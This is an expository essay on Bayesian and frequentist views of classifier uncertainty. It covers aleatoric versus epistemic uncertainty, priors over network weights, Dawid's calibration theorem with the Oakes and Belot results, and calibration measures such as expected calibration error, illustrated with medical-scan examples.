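# Bayesian uncertainty and operational reliability as targets for deployed classifiers

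## Two readings of a classifier's uncertainty

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a medical scan to "disease" or "no disease". Many classifiers also return a probability for each class, and people act on those probabilities. A hospital might let the program clear every scan with a probability of disease near zero and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist. Researchers disagree about what these probabilities should be. Some want a Bayesian quantity, the degree of belief that follows from a prior opinion and the data. Others treat the probabilities as a decision aid and judge them by how they have performed on cases whose true class later became known.

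### What the classifier outputs

The last step in a neural network classifier is usually the softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These numbers are a *first-order prediction*, which gives one probability for each class, given an input. With two classes, a single probability is enough, such as 0.8 for disease.

If the program had been trained on a slightly different set of patients, or from a different random starting point, it might have given the same scan 0.4, and a reader cannot tell from the 0.8 whether it would have. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, made a similar criticism of ordinary deep networks, whose normalised scores do not necessarily capture uncertainty about the model itself.

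A *second-order prediction*, a distribution over possible first-order predictions, is meant to supply the missing part. Suppose five networks give one scan the probabilities 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, and give another scan 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.10. The *mean prediction* is 0.80 for both, so a system that acts only on the mean will treat the two scans alike. But the *spread*, or how much the individual predictions disagree, is tiny for the first scan and large for the second. Researchers measure spread by variance or mutual information, a quantity calculated from entropies.

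The Bayesian way to obtain a second-order prediction starts from the network's weights, the adjustable numbers (often millions of them) that training sets. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights, $w$. The Bayesian instead begins with a *prior* $p(w)$, a distribution over settings chosen before seeing any data, and updates it on the training data $D$ by Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

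The result is the *posterior*. A setting of the weights gets a large share of it if the prior favoured that setting and if it predicts the training labels well. Each setting gives its own first-order prediction for a new scan $x$, so the posterior over weights carries over into a second-order prediction for that scan. The mean prediction for class $y$ is then

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

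Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, because $p(D)$ requires a sum over every possible setting of the weights. Kendall and Gal approximated it with Monte Carlo dropout. They ran the same image through the network many times, masking a different random part of the weights each time, and averaged the softmax outputs.

To build an *ensemble*, the developer trains the same architecture several times from different random starting points and averages the networks' predictions. The procedure has no explicit posterior, although some Bayesians regard it as a Bayesian method.

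### Chance and ignorance

The spread is supposed to track *epistemic* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the true class probabilities given the input. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is what would remain for someone who knew those probabilities.

*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty for classifiers. Let $P_{\text{test}}(\cdot \mid f)$ be the true class probabilities for cases with features $f$, and let $P_{\text{classif}}$ be the classifier's own probabilities. Even if the two coincide, the classifier will make some mistakes, and the uncertainty behind those mistakes is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the two may differ, for example when someone trains a model on one type of data and deploys it in a different setting.

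Uncertainty can change from aleatoric to epistemic without changing in amount. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, an expert panel's review of a method for estimating earthquake hazard, gives the example of a coin toss. Before the toss, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Once the coin has landed and the result is still hidden, there is just as much uncertainty, but all of it is epistemic.

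The same contrast applies to a classifier. Suppose a screening program assigns each of 1,000 scans a 0.8 probability of disease, and follow-up tests show that 800 of those patients have it. At least two quite different situations fit this description.

- **World 1.** Every scan has a true chance of 0.8. Patients with indistinguishable images differ in whether they are ill, and the image contains nothing that would separate them. Someone who knew the true class probabilities would still answer 0.8 each time, so the uncertainty is all aleatoric.
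- **World 2.** The image settles the matter in every case: 800 scans are certain positives and 200 are certain negatives. The deciding detail is in the pixels, but the classifier does not pick it up and cannot tell which scans are which. Someone who knew the true class probabilities would get every scan right, so the uncertainty is all epistemic.

(In World 1 the count would rarely come out at exactly 800. If the cases are independent, chance would typically move it by a dozen or so either way, and the example ignores this.)

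In World 1, an ideal second-order prediction would put all its weight on a probability of 0.8, so its variance would be zero. In World 2, it would put 80% of its weight on a probability of 1 and 20% on a probability of 0, so its variance would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The mean prediction is 0.8 in both worlds.

### Where the two terms came from

The distinction between probability as chance and probability as knowledge is much older than machine learning, but engineers assessing rare disasters turned it into working categories. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes how analysts applied these categories to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear-waste repository in the United States. They classified possible disruptions to the site over the 10,000-year regulatory period as stochastic, or aleatory, uncertainty, and their own imprecise knowledge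 of many of the model's inputs as subjective, or epistemic, uncertainty.

Engineers soon noticed that the division between random and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. In the earthquake case, the National Academies panel explained, an analyst can represent future earthquakes as random events spread over a region, or as the product of particular faults whose number and position are unknown. The total uncertainty and the mean hazard are about the same in both models, but far more of the uncertainty is epistemic in the fault-based one. The committee whose method the panel was reviewing had acknowledged that some thinkers, such as the probabilist Bruno de Finetti, recognise only uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

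Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, took a pragmatic approach, classing an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and as aleatory otherwise. The label therefore depends partly on the modeller's prospects of reducing the uncertainty. They also argued that the distinction matters because epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, a point that matters a good deal for classifiers. For example, if an engineer misjudges the strength of a batch of steel used throughout a building, the error affects every beam. The terms are still used in the field, and Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe applications in which both kinds coexist and interact.

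Machine-learning researchers had occasionally used the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" before 2017. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) attributes their popularity to Yarin Gal's work of 2016 and 2017, including his paper with Kendall. That paper opened with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which a driver-assistance system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and suggested that a system that could flag its own uncertainty might have avoided the crash. Kendall and Gal then trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene and mapped both kinds of uncertainty over the image. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and for things far away, while epistemic uncertainty was high where the scene was visually difficult, including a footpath that the network failed to mark out.

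They defined epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) calls this the most-cited definition in the field and disputes it. Defining epistemic uncertainty by true class probabilities leaves open whether more data would reduce it.

### Belief or instrument

On the first reading, the number a classifier assigns to a scan is a belief, and it is right if a rational person would hold that belief given the prior and the evidence. *Parsimonious Inference* (2021) takes this view with little hedging. It argues that rational beliefs must be free of contradiction and account for all the available evidence, including new observations as they arrive, and that the Bayesian paradigm is a uniquely rigorous way to quantify the remaining uncertainty.

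Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, argues that averaging over settings of the weights makes an approach Bayesian, more than the prior or Bayes' rule does. A large network has many settings that fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on new inputs. Ordinary training picks one of them and predicts with it alone. The average in the second equation above uses all of them, and Wilson regards that equation as uncontroversial because it follows from the sum and product rules of probability. He concedes that any prior will be imperfect but asks what the alternative is. The usual one is to act as if a finite dataset had determined the weights completely.

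A belief can be rational and still fit the world badly, and this possibility motivates the second reading. People trust a thermometer because its readings have matched a reference, and on this view a classifier's uncertainty deserves trust for the same sort of reason. About 80% of the scans marked 0.8 should turn out positive, and the classifier should be wrong more often on the cases it marks as more uncertain.

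Melev and Kauermann (2025) give a mathematical basis for this reading in *Position*. They point out that Bayesian updating also solves an optimisation problem, which is to find the weighting of models that fits the data well without straying too far from the prior. In their view, nothing in that optimisation expresses uncertainty about the world. A posterior that puts 95% of its weight in some region therefore shows only that 95% of this particular ensemble, built with this particular prior, lies there. To learn how often the resulting prediction intervals contain the right answer, one has to check them over a population of cases and datasets. They credit Bayesian methods with "valid belief updating" and frequentist methods with "valid behavioral properties".

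The two readings are closer in practice than they sound. Wilson cites measured gains in accuracy and calibration as part of his case. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) takes its concepts from probability theory and approximate Bayesian inference, but it tests uncertainty estimates by their behaviour, for instance by checking whether they fall on average as the training set grows. It also criticises the wide disagreement among researchers about what "probability", "uncertainty" and "calibration" mean, which is probably one reason the argument so often repeats itself.

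### Three questions inside one

Another reason is that "what is the right target for a classifier's uncertainty?" combines at least three questions: what the number means, what the method should compute, and what evidence someone should demand before deploying the system. Answering any one leaves the others largely open.

What a classifier's probability means doesn't determine how it must be computed. A 0.8 on a scan might express a belief about that patient, the share of positives in a group of similar patients, or just the average output of some networks. (In World 2 no individual scan has a true chance of 0.8, so the figure can't be that scan's true chance.) Wilson counts an ensemble as an approximate Bayesian average because its members are good and varied settings of the weights, and adds that an accurate mean prediction doesn't require faithful samples from the posterior. An engineer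 with no interest in Bayes could run the same ensemble because it scored well in tests. Melev and Kauermann also separate meaning from method, since they are content to compute a posterior but deny that it means what Bayesians take it to mean.

An action that is best by a decision-maker's own beliefs may be a poor one given the facts, so Bickford Smith and colleagues say that evaluation needs an external check, such as a sensor or a human expert (who may also be wrong). Someone can accept that point and still think of 0.8 as a belief, because what the number means and how well it holds up when tested are separate questions. The real disagreement arises when people use the answer to one question to settle the other, for example when they accept a correct derivation from a prior in place of a test, or take a good test record to show which kind of uncertainty the classifier has.

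Bayes' rule can also be applied only at the point of release, to a classifier that need not contain a prior or a posterior itself. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), a safety assessor uses evidence gathered before operation to form a prior over the classifier's rates of false positives and false negatives. The assessor then watches the classifier make $n$ decisions, counts the errors of each type, and updates the prior. The calculation assumes that the cases come from a stable pattern of use. Since assessors may find it hard to defend one exact prior, the method can also search a set of priors for the one that gives the reliability claim the least support after the update, and report that level of support.

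## Bayesian uncertainty and the argument for it

A real network has millions of weights, but the Bayesian calculation works the same way when the weights have only two possible settings, A and B. In this example, the developer's prior gives each setting a probability of one half. The training data are three scans, the first two from patients with the disease and the third from a healthy patient. Setting A gives the three scans disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and setting B gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4.

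The *likelihood* of a setting is the probability it gave to the labels that actually turned up. For A this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, where the last factor is 0.7 because the third patient was healthy. For B it is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.252. The prior favoured neither setting and A predicted the labels twice as well, so the posterior is two thirds for A and one third for B. If A gives a new scan 0.9 and B gives it 0.3, the mean prediction is

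$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.3 = 0.7$$

A developer whose prior put one third on A and two thirds on B would have reached a posterior of one half on each and a mean prediction of 0.6. More scans would usually bring the two developers' posteriors closer together. But the data for a deep network typically leave a great many settings plausible, as Wilson stresses, so the choice of prior can still matter.

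### Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

To divide a classifier's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, researchers most often use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. If the probability of disease is $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, as for a fair coin toss. It is about 0.47 bits when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when $p$ is 1 or 0.

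Taking the entropy of the mean prediction gives the total uncertainty. Taking the entropy of each first-order prediction separately, and then averaging, gives the aleatoric part. The total is never the smaller of the two, and the difference between them is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which serves as the epistemic part:

$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\,H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

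If two models with equal posterior weight both give a scan a probability of 0.5, the mean is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the mean and total uncertainty are unchanged, but each model's own entropy is only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic.

Those 0.53 bits are how much an observer would expect to learn from this patient's true label about which model is right. Before seeing the label, the observer is split evenly between the models, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. By Bayes' rule, a positive label shifts the split to 90/10 and a negative one to 10/90, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty in either case.

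The same calculation distinguishes the two scans in the earlier five-network example, which both had a mean prediction of 0.80. Small discrepancies in the sums come from rounding.

| First-order predictions | Mean prediction | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
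| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

All of these figures come from the second-order prediction alone, not from the true class probabilities, so *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats the two parts as estimates. Under suitable assumptions, the average entropy is the best estimate, given that posterior, of the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, but it can still be badly wrong. Suppose the image with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 contains a detail that settles the diagnosis, but neither model has learned to detect it. The formula then gives 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, although the true amount is zero.

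### The argument by premises

The case for acting on these numbers, as opposed to some other summary of the data, has four premises.

1. A rational person's degrees of belief are probabilities.
2. A rational person revises them by conditioning on what they learn.
3. The classifier's prior and likelihood express the beliefs of some such person.
4. The program computes the posterior that follows from them and from the training data.

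If all four are true, this person should act on the uncertainty that the classifier outputs. The conclusion applies to a particular person, and a hospital that buys the program may not share the developer's beliefs.

The best-known argument for treating degrees of belief as probabilities is the Dutch book argument. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives a version that goes back to de Finetti, in which your probability for an event is the price at which you would consider a bet on it fair, whichever side you had to take. Suppose a radiologist gives one scan a probability of 0.8 for disease and 0.4 for no disease. She would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the patient is ill, and 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the patient is healthy. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and exactly one pays, so she loses 20 cents whether or not the patient is ill. Beliefs are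 *coherent* if no set of bets based on them guarantees a loss, and coherent beliefs have to follow the laws of probability.

De Finetti had a parallel argument that uses penalties instead of bets. The radiologist's penalty is the squared distance between each of her two numbers and the outcome, added together. This comes to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 if the patient is ill and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 if not. With 0.7 and 0.3, her penalty would be 0.18 or 0.98, which is lower in both cases. The two arguments lead to the same notion of coherence, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane worked out when this still holds for other strictly proper scoring rules. (A proper scoring rule is a loss that a forecaster minimises in expectation by reporting the probability they believe.) Leonard Savage reached a similar result from preferences, showing that anyone whose choices between actions satisfy his axioms chooses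 as if they were maximising expected utility under some probability distribution.

People have disputed the details of all three arguments, but the more important limitation for classifiers is that coherence is a weak requirement. The softmax function already makes the class probabilities for each scan sum to one, so even an untrained network passes the radiologist's test. In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane gave the example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, but Kadane expected them to be proved wrong within days.

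The case for conditioning extends the betting argument to bets that are called off unless some piece of evidence turns up. Coherent prices for those bets have to follow the multiplication law, which fixes today's probability of disease *given* a certain set of labels. Adopting that probability once the labels arrive also requires sticking to the plan made beforehand. That seems reasonable as long as the plan covered everything that could happen. Kadane doubted that anyone's plan does, since the planner would have to anticipate every future discovery that might bear on the forecasts and decide in advance how much each would count. Developers who change a network's architecture after seeing it fail are not conditioning, and most people would think them right to make the change.

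### Whose beliefs are the priors over weights?

The premise that the prior expresses someone's beliefs is harder to defend, because people don't have beliefs about individual weights in a network. The usual prior for a Bayesian neural network treats every weight as an independent draw from the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, called this the de facto standard and doubted whether it reflects what anyone believes.

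They looked instead at the weights that ordinary training produces. In fully connected networks, where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, very large weights were more common than they would be under a Gaussian distribution. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, neighbouring weights within a filter were strongly correlated. Priors with these features improved classification accuracy on several image datasets, but for the fully connected networks, calibration got worse on handwritten digits and better on pictures of clothing. The new priors did not consistently remove the need for "tempering", an adjustment that makes the posterior narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes.

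This is sensible engineering, but modelling the prior on the weights of trained networks makes it a record of what has worked before. If those networks learned from the same dataset, the method also uses some of the data twice. Fortuin and colleagues acknowledge a relation to "empirical Bayes", in which the analyst fits parts of the prior to the data, and say that they took only the general shape of the distribution from the trained weights.

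Wilson replies that we should look for beliefs in the prior over functions from images to probabilities, not in the prior over weights. The prior over weights and the architecture together imply this prior over functions, which is the one that affects predictions. A developer who chooses a convolutional network, for example, builds in the expectation that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in the image, even if they have no preference among weight settings. Wilson thinks a vague prior over weights often describes our state of mind quite well, because we want a network of a certain form and don't much care which weights it ends up with. He notes that an equally vague prior over functions would be disastrous, since it would amount to expecting random noise.

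I think this reply is right about where beliefs could enter, but it doesn't show whether anyone expects the functions that a standard prior implies.

 

In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) drew weights at random from a standard Gaussian prior and plotted the resulting functions. The functions curved with two layers but tended towards straight horizontal lines by eight, so the prior amounted to a strong expectation that the input makes no difference to the output. A developer who chose this prior for such a network would have made that assumption without meaning to.

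In the remedy proposed by Tran and colleagues, the developer first uses a Gaussian process to describe the functions they expect. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, with interpretable settings for how far a function typically varies and how quickly. An algorithm then adjusts the prior over weights until functions drawn from the network resemble functions drawn from the Gaussian process. Tran and colleagues reported consistent improvements over other priors. They also attributed poor posteriors to poor priors and likelihoods rather than to the Bayesian method itself, since Bayes' rule follows from the axioms of probability.

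That defence protects Bayes' rule, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a given classifier, because the prior's faults carry over to the output. Tran and colleagues also concede that their preference for Gaussian processes is "essentially heuristic". A person could plausibly believe a prior over functions, which is real progress, but most developers still pick one because it is convenient or has performed well. Support for a prior chosen this way comes from test results, not from the coherence argument.

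### Wrong models and approximate posteriors

The likelihood and the architecture are assumptions too, and a Bayesian calculation can produce very high confidence when they are wrong. Suppose a model has only two possible settings, with equal prior weight. One gives every scan in some group a 0.9 probability of illness, and the other gives 0.1. If 60 of the first 100 patients turn out to be ill, each of those 60 multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 setting by nine, and each of the other 40 divides them by nine. The final odds are $9^{20}$ to 1, or about ten billion billion to one.

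The posterior now has almost no spread, so the epistemic uncertainty is practically zero. The mean prediction is 0.9, but the actual share of positives is 0.6. Before there was any data, the same calculation gave 0.5, which was closer.

In general, as Wilson explains, a Bayesian average assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and includes others only because the data haven't yet shown which one it is. If the truth is a combination of several settings, the average may get worse as data accumulate. He regards this as a minor worry for modern networks, which are flexible enough that concentrating on one setting is often desirable. He may well be right for scans like those in the training set, but the posterior can't confirm this because it only compares the network's possible settings with one another.

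Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) note in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that Bayesian methods for deep learning often require significant computation, and they call for better approximations. Fortuin and colleagues, for example, sampled from their posteriors by running five separate chains for each combination of network, prior and dataset, and each chain made 2,700 passes through the training data. By comparison, the ordinary networks they had trained on handwritten digits took 450 passes.

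Developers can test the posterior computation separately from the model's assumptions. The blog post *Bayesian Posteriors are Calibrated by Definition* explains that if someone draws parameters from the prior and then simulates data from the model, exact posterior intervals contain the true parameters at their stated rate. If an algorithm's intervals miss that rate in simulation, it is computing the wrong posterior. Even if the algorithm passes this test, the prior and likelihood may not fit any hospital's patients.

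Wilson is comfortable with approximating the posterior. He points out that ordinary training is like a Bayesian calculation that puts the whole posterior on a single parameter setting, so even a crude approximation with some spread should usually be an improvement. His question about what the alternative is matters here, because not averaging over settings is also a choice, and often a worse one than averaging approximately.

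The coherence argument supports acting on the posterior that follows from one's beliefs, but not on a number that only approximates it. If that posterior is poor, a closer approximation may not predict better. Whether ensembles and other approximations beat a single network therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the results are a separate argument from coherence.

### Dawid's theorem

Someone who accepts all four premises may still ask whether a coherent person's probabilities will match what happens. Dawid proved a theorem that seems to show they will. He imagined a weather forecaster who each day states a probability of rain for the next day, knowing how all the earlier forecasts turned out. A critic chooses which days to check, using any rule that relies only on information available before the outcome. The rule could be "every day with a forecast close to 30%", but not "every day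 that stayed dry", which would make any forecaster look bad.

Let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast on the days picked up to day $k$, and $p_k$ the share of those days on which it rained. Write $\Pi$ for the forecaster's own probability distribution over all possible weather histories. If the critic goes on picking days for ever, then

$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0 \quad \text{with } \Pi\text{-probability one}$$

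Given everything known the day before, a coherent forecaster expects each day's error (one if it rains or zero if it doesn't, minus the forecast) to average zero. Otherwise, the forecaster would have given a different forecast. Errors like that cancel in the long run, as gains and losses do in a fair game. So a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated on this selection of days and on any other the critic might have made.

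However, this certainty is relative to $\Pi$, which includes any mistakes the forecaster has made. Kadane's believer in rainy odd-numbered days is also certain of being calibrated. In a subtler case from Dawid, the forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature, a value that the temperature is equally likely to fall above or below. Suppose the temperature exceeds the median on 80 of the first 100 days. The forecaster's own distribution gave a result this lopsided a chance of less than one in a billion. But coherence still requires the forecaster to treat the next day as an even bet, because the next median already takes those 100 days into account. Shifting it upwards to correct for the bad record would be incoherent.

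Dawid took this as a problem for the theory of coherence. He found compelling the principle, which Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, that nobody should give probability zero to something that might well happen, and forecasters clearly can be miscalibrated. Kadane was less troubled. He took the theorem to mean that in the infinitely distant future the forecaster will have learned everything there is to learn about tomorrow's rain, and he noted that no finite record contradicts a claim about an infinite limit. That is true, but the temperature case needs only 100 days, and it would be hard to take seriously a forecaster who stood by the even bet after such a record.

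If the model includes the true distribution of the data and the prior rules out no part of the model, then under standard technical conditions the forecasts will become calibrated in fact and not just in the forecaster's opinion. This guarantee therefore depends on whether the model is right.

Deployed classifiers also tend to lack the daily feedback that the theorem assumes. Developers usually fix the weights before release, and the program then scores thousands of scans without receiving any of the outcomes. If the two equally weighted models give 0.9 and 0.1 to every scan of a certain type, a forecaster with feedback would move quickly towards one model or the other after a few outcomes, but a classifier with fixed weights keeps giving 0.5. A coherent Bayesian who believes the posterior expects either about 90% or about 10% of those scans to be positive, and is therefore all but certain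 that the frozen classifier will be *miscalibrated* on them.

Dawid himself wrote that the dilemma is harmless when the forecaster is a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis tuned on a training set of patients. People use such a system tentatively and modify or discard it once its predictions conflict with what happens. Nobody has to be certain of its calibration, because nobody has to adopt its probabilities as their own. But the argument from coherence assumes that the prior and likelihood express someone's beliefs, and a developer who relies on Dawid's answer gives up that assumption.

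### Oakes and Belot

Dawid left open whether some prior might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could be. He made the chance of rain depend on the forecast in such a way that the two are never equal. In a simple version, the chance is 0.9 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0.1 otherwise. The forecaster has to commit before the weather is known, so whatever the prior, it rains on 90% of the days with low forecasts and 10% of the days with high forecasts.

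A patient's tumour doesn't respond to the classifier's output, so a screening program faces nothing as adversarial as Oakes's case. A spam filter comes closer, since senders rewrite their messages to get low scores. For most classifiers, the result matters as a limit on what theory can guarantee, so no prior makes checking unnecessary.

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), argued that failure is in one sense the normal case. He showed that any Bayesian forecaster's calibration fails on "typical" infinite sequences of snowy and snowless days, even if the critic only separates days with forecasts of at least one half from days with lower forecasts. In a construction resembling Oakes's, one can follow any finite record with a long enough run of days on which it snows exactly when the forecast is below one half, and the record looks bad again. Yet the forecaster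 gives the whole set of failures probability zero, and Belot concluded that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance.

"Typical" here is a technical term meaning that the exceptions form a small set in a topological sense. It implies nothing about how often typical sequences occur. A fair coin, for example, almost always produces a sequence with a stable share of heads, yet such sequences are exceptions in the topological sense. Belot's result therefore gives no reason to expect a given classifier to fail, but it does make it hard to dismiss the failures as a few freak cases.

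Some philosophers have tried to allow for modesty by changing the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes countable additivity, which requires the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events to add up to the probability that one of them happens. Without that assumption, a person can give failure a positive probability. In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) examined two proposals for "modest" beliefs of this general sort, one by Elga and one by Nielsen and Stewart, and argued that both allow a worse outcome, where a person's beliefs converge to certainty in a falsehood.

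That dispute matters little in practice. Over any finite run, a coherent forecaster can give serious miscalibration a tiny but positive probability, as in the temperature example, and a probability that small is enough to make the record of 80 days in 100 alarming. How the forecaster should respond is a separate question.

### Inferring by Bayes and checking by frequencies

Dawid's own answer was that people should treat their probability distributions as tentatively as they would a machine's, and modify or replace a distribution when an event it made very improbable happens. He noted that George Box had proposed something similar in 1980. In Box's view, scientists build a series of Bayesian models, test each against data, and replace it when it no longer seems to describe the world.

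Roderick Little made this into a general programme, drawing on Box, Donald Rubin and others. In *Calibrated Bayes* (2006), he argues that inferences under a given model should be Bayesian, but that assessing the model can and should involve frequentist ideas. He also describes this as a way of designing models, by choosing them carefully so that their Bayesian inferences have good frequency properties. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* adds that the tests should cover realistic situations more general than those the Bayesian derivation assumed. A developer who followed this advice would compute a posterior from the best prior and architecture available, then check the resulting probabilities on patients from hospitals that the model's assumptions did not cover.

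This compromise drops the weakest parts of the argument by premises. The prior no longer has to be anyone's considered opinion. Both the prior and an approximate posterior can be justified by the good predictions they lead to. Bayes' rule is still useful for turning assumptions and data into a probability for each new scan, including kinds of scan for which no track record exists.

One drawback of calibrated Bayes is that changing the model after a bad check is incoherent by the standards that motivated the Bayesian calculation. Dawid conceded that nothing guarantees the revised forecasts will be better calibrated, and he could find no clear logical principles for deciding which checks to run or how bad a result should be before the model is rejected. A method with no prior can also pass the checks, so if they alone decide which methods are acceptable, a supporter of calibrated Bayes needs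 some further reason to insist on a posterior, such as its behaviour where test data are scarce.

The choice of checks matters a good deal, as another of Dawid's examples brings out. A forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the other days, and starts with a prior that is uniform between 0 and 1. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$, the forecast for the next day is

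$$\frac{r+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose rain actually comes in spells, so that a rainy day is more likely after another rainy day. If it rains on 30% of days overall, the forecasts settle near 0.3 and are well calibrated, although the model is wrong. The error appears only when a critic checks the days after rain separately. It might have rained on 60% of those days, while the forecasts for them were still close to 0.3.

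## What good calibration shows

Dawid's rain forecaster passes a check on all days together and fails one on the days after rain, so a claim of calibration is incomplete until it specifies which cases the check covers. For a classifier with two classes, the usual check pools all the cases that received the same probability. Let $S$ be the probability of disease that the classifier gives a scan, and let $Y$ be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value $s$ that it gives,

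$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s$$

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, there are several ways to group cases when checking calibration. *Top-class* calibration considers only the class given the highest probability. When that probability is 0.6, the class should be correct 60% of the time. *Classwise* calibration applies the same requirement to each class separately, so 20% of all the cases given 0.2 for viral pneumonia should have it. *Joint* calibration groups only cases that received exactly the same list of probabilities, and requires every probability on the list to match the frequency of its class in that group. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) ranks these notions in that order, from weakest to strongest, and extends such tests to sets of classifiers.

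The differences can matter to a doctor. Suppose a program classifies chest scans as healthy, viral pneumonia or bacterial pneumonia, and its outputs fall into four groups of equal size.

| Group | Stated: healthy, viral, bacterial | Actual shares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| B | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
| C | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| D | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |

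The top class is always "healthy", and its probability is right in every group. The program is also classwise calibrated. For example, groups B and C both received 0.3 for bacterial pneumonia, and their actual shares of 0.4 and 0.2 average to 0.3. But a doctor deciding who needs antibiotics would find twice as many bacterial cases in B as in C, and only a joint check reveals this difference.

Most researchers still check calibration only for the top class, largely because the stricter versions need far more data. With a thousand classes, few cases will share the same list of predicted probabilities. *What is Your Metric Telling You?* (2022) found that error measures based only on the predicted class failed to capture calibration under several other definitions that matter in practice. Many common methods for correcting a classifier's probabilities also failed to improve all the measures together.

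### Estimating calibration error

The most common summary of top-class calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The tester sorts cases into bins by stated probability, compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ cases, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share correct}_m - \text{mean stated probability}_m\,\big|$$

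Here is an example with 2,000 scans.

| Stated probability of the top class | Scans | Mean stated | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.035.

Some of this could be chance. If the classifier were exactly right to give 0.8, the share correct among 1,000 independent cases would still vary from one test set to another, with a standard error of

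$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

Chance alone would therefore produce a gap of 0.02 or more about one time in nine. The gap of 0.05 in the top bin is more than five standard errors, so the classifier really is overconfident there. Because the formula uses absolute values, chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of about 0.011 on a test of this size.

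The choice of bins matters at least as much. Suppose the middle bin contains two groups of 500 scans. In the first, the mean stated probability is 0.75 and 83% of the predictions are correct. In the second, the mean is 0.85 and 73% are correct. Together they give the small gap in the table. If the tester puts each group in its own bin, the gaps become 0.08 and 0.12, and the ECE rises from 0.035 to 0.075, although no prediction has changed.

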